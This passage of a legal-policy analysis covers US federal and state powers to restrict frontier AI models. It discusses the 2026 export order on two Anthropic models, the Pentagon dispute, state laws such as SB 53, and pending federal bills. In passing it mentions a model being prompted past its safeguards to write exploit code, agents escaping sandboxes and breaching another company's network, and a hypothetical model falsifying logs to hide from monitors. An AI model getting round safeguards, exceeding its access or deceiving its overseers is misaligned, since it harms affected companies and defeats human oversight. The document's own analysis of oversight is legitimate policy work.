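The administration also argues that cooperation is practical. A White House spokeswoman called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry," IAPP reported. The best argument for this approach is speed, because a model can become outdated while an agency is still reading public comments on a rule about it. The agencies apparently finished their framework in about two months, whereas CISA took two years just to propose its incident-reporting rule, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule on training runs.

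But a voluntary framework can be both quick and public. The three agencies published their October practices without writing a regulation. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from industry, universities and civil society, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The government could have released an unclassified version of the framework on the day it was finished.

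Some of De Mooy's proposals have drawbacks. She wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether their model will need a review, but they often don't know what a model can do until they test it. She would also let a release go ahead when the review period expires, unless officials cite a legal power to stop it. That would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also reward a developer that answered questions slowly, especially if the reviewers were short of staff.

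Secrecy can also keep employees from sharing evidence of danger. The order allows the government to share its classified assessments with developers, and some staff will presumably read them. Suppose the engineer learns from one that the model in Monday's test can escape from most sandboxes. That would be strong evidence for a warning, but the engineer couldn't safely share it with a congressional aide who lacks a clearance. The engineer could still report the gap in the network, as long as the description came entirely from unclassified work.

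## Federal powers to restrict or halt a model

No federal statute lets an official stop an AI model simply because it is dangerous, but in June 2026 the government used an export-control law to take two frontier models off the market. A few months earlier, it had excluded their developer, Anthropic, from military purchasing. Officials have several other powers that might delay a model, but they are not known to have used any to restrict a frontier developer.

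| Power | Who acts | What they must find | Speed | What it can restrict | Route to court | Used on a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license requirement, 50 U.S.C. 4817 and 15 C.F.R. 744.22 | Commerce Department | Emerging technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Immediate, by letter | Exports, and releases of technology to foreign persons | District court, mainly for constitutional claims or a clear excess of authority | Yes, June 2026 |
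| Exclusion from purchasing, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of an agency | A significant supply chain risk, a national security need, and no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Immediate if urgent, otherwise after notice | The agency's purchases and contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Yes, March 2026; upheld in September |
| Exclusion from purchasing, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense Secretary | Much the same, but the risk must come from an adversary | After internal review and notice to Congress | Purchases for national security systems | District court | Yes, March 2026; struck down in August |
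| Defense Production Act orders, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | President, or an agency acting for him | A national defense need, with further findings for civilian markets | Days to weeks | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | District court | Threatened, February 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers, 50 U.S.C. 1701–1702 | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat from a substantially foreign source | Same day | Transactions with a foreign interest | District court | No known use |
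| FTC injunction, 15 U.S.C. 53(b) | FTC, then a judge | Reason to believe a company is breaking, or about to break, a law the FTC enforces | Days, once the FTC has evidence | The unlawful practice | A judge decides first | Investigation only |
| Prosecution for computer intrusion, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Justice Department | Proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt | Months or years | Past conduct | Criminal trial | No known charge |

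### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

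On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports, and it takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic required a license before the company could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

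The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

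Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. Administration officials and allies explained the decision afterwards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

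Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company ran that comparison itself and had a lot to gain from the result, but the government does not appear to have published evidence that contradicts it.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong." Both accounts could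 be true, because a strong safeguard can still leave a serious risk. Without CAISI's findings, it is hard to tell how much technical work supported the order.

Commerce ended the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. His letter, seen by Reuters, said Anthropic had agreed to three things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

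- It would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

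The order lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The figure is 19 days in accounts that measure the outage, because public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

### How a rule about foreign access halted a domestic service

Export law also applies within the United States. If an American company reveals controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to verify every user's citizenship or immigration status, and it had no reliable way to do so.

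A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company can owe civil penalties even for an unintentional one. Facing these possible penalties, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours. A developer that had already verified its users could have kept the domestic service running, so this way of halting a model may work less well against a company that has prepared for it.

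Using a model remotely is probably not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends and receives text without seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology isn't a "release" of it. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, from the rule on deemed exports. Sharing object code isn't a release merely because a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

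According to Mondaq, the bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under those controls, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to regulate such access.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein also suggests arguing that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. But the June letter required a license for the models and didn't identify any such answers.

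The law is clearer about weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release.

The department's reliance on section 4817 had another weakness. The statute requires agencies to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. Kessler testified that the June letter needed no interagency review, and the department sent it three days after the models came out.

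Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge nothing to decide. No ruling on the order's legality appears to have followed.

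The order was therefore effective without any court approving the theory behind it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

This is also the closest known case of a private warning leading officials to halt a frontier model. But the warning came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. An engineer who calls a committee's staff is unlikely to get a response from the commerce secretary within three days.

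### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supply chain risk designation bars a supplier's products from some government work. The Pentagon applied one to Anthropic after a disagreement over how the military could use Claude.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

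On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. President Trump announced at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Hegseth also announced that defense contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, and on 3 March he made a formal designation.

He used two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any comparable AI model, and had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had a back door into systems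 already in use. Its only written justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions.

Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company right after calling it a threat.

Section 4713 of Title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority thought Hegseth acted because contract talks failed, and found no causal link between Anthropic's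 advocacy and his decision. It also held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough process when national security required speed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her view, the majority's reading left a contractor to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

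On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on 13 November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) described such requests as unlikely to succeed but gave this one a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling.

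The section 4713 exclusion remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California court granted a permanent injunction, so Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other. Defense contractors may have to stop using Claude in work under a covered contract, but it is less clear whether this includes an accounting program that runs on Claude.

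The exclusion doesn't stop Anthropic from training a model or selling it to anyone else. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the exclusion had damaged the company's reputation much, noting that Anthropic's valuation had since reportedly risen above $900 billion.

### Pressure to loosen safeguards

The Pentagon's designation is a poor example of safety oversight, because the government was trying to remove limits on how it could use a model. An employee who wants stricter testing has little to gain from a power that penalizes restrictions. The June order at least had the stated aim of making a model harder to misuse. Both actions punished Anthropic, and Hegseth encouraged people to see them as one campaign by celebrating the June order as proof that he had been right.

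The Pentagon had a legitimate concern that commanders can't depend on a weapons system that may refuse to work, and the D.C. Circuit cited tasks that Claude had declined. Judge Lin agreed that the military was free to choose another supplier. The designation went further by treating Anthropic as a threat. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, any developer that trains its own limits into a model sold to the government risks the same treatment. That risk gives executives a commercial reason to reject an employee's proposal for a new safeguard.

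The D.C. Circuit docket includes a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google staff filed in their personal capacities. Such a brief lets technical staff present their views to a federal judge, though the court doesn't have to respond to it.

An agency could try to use section 4713 to reduce risk, for example by removing a model whose agents had repeatedly escaped from tests. The statute refers to what a "person" may do to a product, so it might not cover a model that misbehaves on its own. Even if it did, the agency would protect only its own systems and contracts.

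### Defense Production Act orders

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He didn't carry out the threat. Judge Lin later observed that invoking the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, the opposite of what the designation implied.

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to perform defense contracts before other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. It is uncertain whether an order could force a company to remove safeguards from a product. The government would say it was only asking for priority access to a service the company already sells. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold Claude without those safeguards, and that retraining the model would create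 a different product.

The Act is even less suited to stopping a model. The president could, in theory, reserve a data center for defense work and leave a developer without the chips it needs for a training run. But the Act exists to secure supplies, and a court would probably ask how the military planned to use the data center. To control the civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. Section 101, which grants these powers, carries the same criminal penalties as section 705, which lets the government demand information, and both sections depend on Congress renewing them.

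### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can declare one in a day, and the Treasury Department can then forbid dealings with named people or companies.

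Presidents have used the law to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, but none is known to have used it to stop an American frontier developer. Because the Treasury has already restricted some cloud services to Russia, Harvard Law Review considers the law as a substitute for the June export order, but finds it an even weaker basis. The law forbids the president to regulate "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology, Executive Order 13873, mainly concerns products that foreign adversaries supply to the United States.

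Almost every large developer has foreign customers or investors, which would give a president some transactions to block, but he would still need a foreign threat. An American company's careless test is hard to describe as one unless a foreign government was trying to steal or exploit the model.

### Court orders sought by the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission can ask a federal judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating, or is about to violate, a law the agency enforces. The judge can issue a temporary order within days. Because a judge has to approve any restriction, the company normally gets to argue its case before the restriction takes effect or soon afterwards.

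The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of deceiving users about facial recognition. Under the settlement, the company had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum was far smaller than OpenAI and agreed to the terms, so the case doesn't show that a judge would order a frontier developer to delete a model over its objection.

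The phrase "about to violate" could apply to the case of the engineer with the doubtful sandbox, because the FTC might conclude from the engineer's memo that Monday's test would break a promise to customers about isolated testing. A judge could then stop the test until the company fixed the gap. But the FTC would have only a weekend to receive the memo, confirm it and authorize a lawsuit, and the judge might instead order the company to correct its claim to customers. As of early December 2026, the FTC had not publicly requested an injunction in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

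### Criminal law after a break-in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The statute appears to cover what OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack, when they copied code and read stored secrets. But prosecutors would still need to show that a person intended the unauthorized access, and an engineer who started a test honestly believing it was isolated did not intend it.

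Proving recklessness would not be enough, because the part of the Act that punishes reckless damage applies only when the access itself was intentional. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against a manager who knew that agents were inside another company's network and let them continue. An employee's dated warning could be important evidence of what the manager knew.

No developer is known to face federal charges over the 2026 incidents. A prosecution would come too late to prevent the intrusion it punishes, though the threat of prison might make executives more careful. The Act also lets victims sue for damages and an injunction, so a company like Hugging Face could ask a judge to forbid further attacks without waiting for the Justice Department.

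### Legal limits on stretching these powers

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who ordered a developer to stop a training run would face the same objection unless he could name a statute that authorized the order, so officials who want to stop a model quickly will be tempted to read an old statute broadly.

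Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide an issue of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a broad reading of the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law does not authorize tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. A licensing system for all frontier models, based on the word "release" in the export regulations, would clearly be open to challenge under the doctrine. A letter about one dangerous model might survive a challenge more easily, since judges are often reluctant to second-guess a specific security decision.

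Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. This would help a developer argue that the FTC has misread its powers, but it may help less with export controls, because the decision was based on the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted most export control decisions from that law. A company that challenges an export order may have to show that the Commerce Department clearly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it misinterpreted the law.

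Developers also have free speech arguments. Both courts in the Anthropic litigation accepted that the company's public advocacy was protected, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the designation. A separate question is whether a model is itself speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but in 2025 a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if a model receives some protection, the government could restrict it for a strong enough reason.

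Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something important, but it can act first in an emergency. Judge Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping these steps. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the outbreak of war with Iran within days of the dispute. If a model were attacking hospitals, almost any judge would let officials act first. The June order would be harder to defend as an emergency measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

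### A model in training that only employees use

None of these powers clearly lets the government stop a model that is still in training and has no users outside the company. Export controls come closest. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and an order covering a model's weights would require a license for any of them with access. This could slow or even halt a project whose key staff are foreign nationals. But a team of citizens and permanent residents could continue the work, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

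The other powers depend on conditions that may not be met while a model is being trained. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a model, but the developer may not be offering it for sale yet. The FTC can act only against an unlawful practice, such as a false promise about how the company tests its models, and criminal law usually applies only when there has been a break-in. Emergency economic powers require a foreign threat. Nobody has tested whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to take away a developer's computers.

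So even an official who fully believed the engineer's warning might have no legal power to cancel Monday's test, and could only ask the company to wait.

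## What state laws add

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law regulating frontier AI developers. These laws require the largest companies to do three things that no federal statute requires: publish a safety plan and follow it, report the most serious incidents to a state office, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

California's SB 53 came first. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied many of its definitions almost word for word. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*,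 also called SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only to "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million a year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
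| Published safety plan | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
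| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for missing or false company filings | Attorney general; the emergency agency for missing or false company filings |
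| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Smaller companies that train such a model must also report incidents, but the penalties in the last row apply only to large developers.

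New York originally planned much higher penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold for counting as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

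### Safety plans and internal models

Each developer writes its own safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what precautions it then takes. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they say what kind of material they removed and why.

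None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety, so if a company promises little, the attorney general has few safety commitments to enforce. If the company makes a specific promise, such as isolated testing, and breaks it, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that such a statement mattered to consumers, but a state attorney general using these laws would not.

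State law also covers models that a company never releases, which the federal review under Executive Order 14409 can easily miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. However, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. California also lets a company choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to the change.

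### An incident report, from discovery to the state office

Suppose a developer uses a new model for its own programming. On the morning of Monday, 1 March 2027, staff discover that the model has been falsifying logs to hide its actions from the company's monitors. They conclude that it could have prepared a major cyberattack without anyone noticing.

The company must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident." All three laws list the same four kinds:

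- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

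The falsified logs fit the last of these. The company would have until Thursday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to report to California. The report can be short, with the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report, which is exempt from public records requests. The office later includes it in an annual summary without identifying the company. SB 53 doesn't let the office test the model or order the company to switch it off. The attorney general could sue if the company failed to report, but a company that promptly reports a very dangerous model breaks no rule.

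Members of the public can also report incidents, and an employee could presumably use the same form. Doing so would be risky in California, because SB 53's whistleblower clause doesn't mention reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois protects safety staff who report to its emergency agency.

The definition leaves out some serious events. The Hugging Face breach caused far too little known harm to qualify on that basis, so it could qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself. OpenAI might dispute that, or how much the breach increased catastrophic risk. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a duty to report, as long as nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. A sandbox gap that an engineer finds before a test doesn't count as an incident.

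### What federal officials can see

Federal officials have no automatic right to these reports, but all three states can share them. California and Illinois expressly allow their offices to send incident reports to the federal government, after seriously considering trade secrets and security. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities," which should include federal agencies. It may also share the summaries about internal models. California can forward whistleblower reports too, so a federal agency may read an employee's letter to the state attorney general.

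A federal rule can also satisfy the state reporting duty, but only after a state office designates it. The rule must be at least roughly as strict as the state's and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, failing to comply with it violates state law.

The details differ in ways that matter to a company hoping to file only once:

- In California, the federal rule replaces the state's incident-reporting rules, and the developer need not send the state a copy.
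- New York still requires a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it.
- Illinois lets a federal rule satisfy the whole act, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

A state can designate guidance as well as a law or regulation, so it could make voluntary federal guidance, such as the October practices on escaped agents, binding on any developer that chose this option. Those practices might not qualify, because the state would have to find their reporting standards strict enough. It is unclear whether California has designated anything yet.

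### Who checks the companies

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the rules on safety plans, public reports and truthful statements. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

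The auditor can read unredacted material, although the company may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. An Illinois auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls, and doesn't have to test the model. The audit could find that the company had fully followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

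On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

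California's SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations," which can assess AI systems and models. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described these organizations as able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it. Developers may have a reason to pay for an audit because it can reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq.

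On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor could withdraw the order, but not the two laws.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's safety plan therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI replied that the plan required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that the plan's wording was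 ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

A private group made this allegation, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. It is unclear whether his office investigated, and no public finding appears to have followed. Letting companies write their own plans also lets them argue about what the plans mean, a problem this dispute illustrates.

The claims in California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach are also unproven, and the reported ones don't include a violation of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta may have found older laws more useful because the breach might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

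From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized annual figures on whistleblower reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. If few incidents are reported, it will be hard to tell whether incidents are rare, the definition is too narrow, or companies aren't reporting them.

### The preemption dispute

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, and tells officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway days later, according to Jones Walker, a law firm.

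The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. It could argue that one state is regulating a national market, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork. A free speech argument may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of speech. Developers could argue that requiring them to publish a safety plan is similar, and the state would answer that a plan for securing a dangerous product is much less political than a report on moderating speech.

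It is unclear whether the Justice Department has challenged any of the three frontier laws in court. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so a legal challenge to it would be about whether such a federal law exists.

Congress could decide whether states may regulate AI, but it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed the moratorium's failure. Several federal bills still propose the idea.

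Supporters of a single national rule object to the cost and confusion of differing state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second view seems more accurate for frontier safety alone, because a company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what all three states require.

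However, the patchwork of state laws could get worse. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues report. If a dozen states each add their own audit, safety staff will spend more time on paperwork. A national office could also compare incidents across all developers and use classified information, which a state emergency agency generally can't do.

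The case for keeping state laws is that nothing would replace them today. If Congress overrode them without creating similar duties, developers could stop publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Newsom said that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership," according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. When he signed the audit laws, he also called on the federal government to adopt robust regulations of its own, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

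Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing and whether a federal rule should be a minimum or a maximum. Representative Lori Trahan is reportedly rewriting a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. That would protect the Illinois audits if the federal rule were weaker, but it wouldn't give companies the single standard they want. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change.

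## Bills that would make federal oversight mandatory

Members of Congress have proposed about a dozen ways to make frontier AI developers answer to the federal government, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most rely on one of four designs:

- **Disclosure and audit:** the developer writes a safety plan, reports risks and incidents, and lets outsiders check its work. It can normally release a model without anyone's approval.
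- **Mandatory testing:** the developer must submit its models to tests that the government runs or supervises.
- **Licensing:** the developer needs official approval before it operates or releases a model.
- **Prohibition or pause:** the law forbids some kinds of development, at least until the government has set safety rules.

A power to shut down a dangerous model can accompany any of them.

Some of these proposals are complete bills, while others are outlines or plans known only from press accounts. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed point.

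| Proposal | Covers | Duties begin | Reports required | Who tests or checks | Power to halt | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; many duties depend on the developer's size | When training starts, with more at release | Safety plan, incidents, quarterly summaries of internal risks | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports; Trahan's reported revision would override only weaker ones | Introduced July 2026 |
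| Great American AI Act | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model | — | Disclosures similar to those in state laws | — | — | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026; later divided |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Before release, though officials can request information earlier | Technical information on request | Energy Department | No release by a developer that refuses to take part | — | Introduced September 2025 |
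| Klobuchar-Cruz testing bill | — | — | Catastrophic dangers | Developers, with government experts | — | — | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | The most powerful systems | — | — | — | Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | — | House bill, July 2026 |
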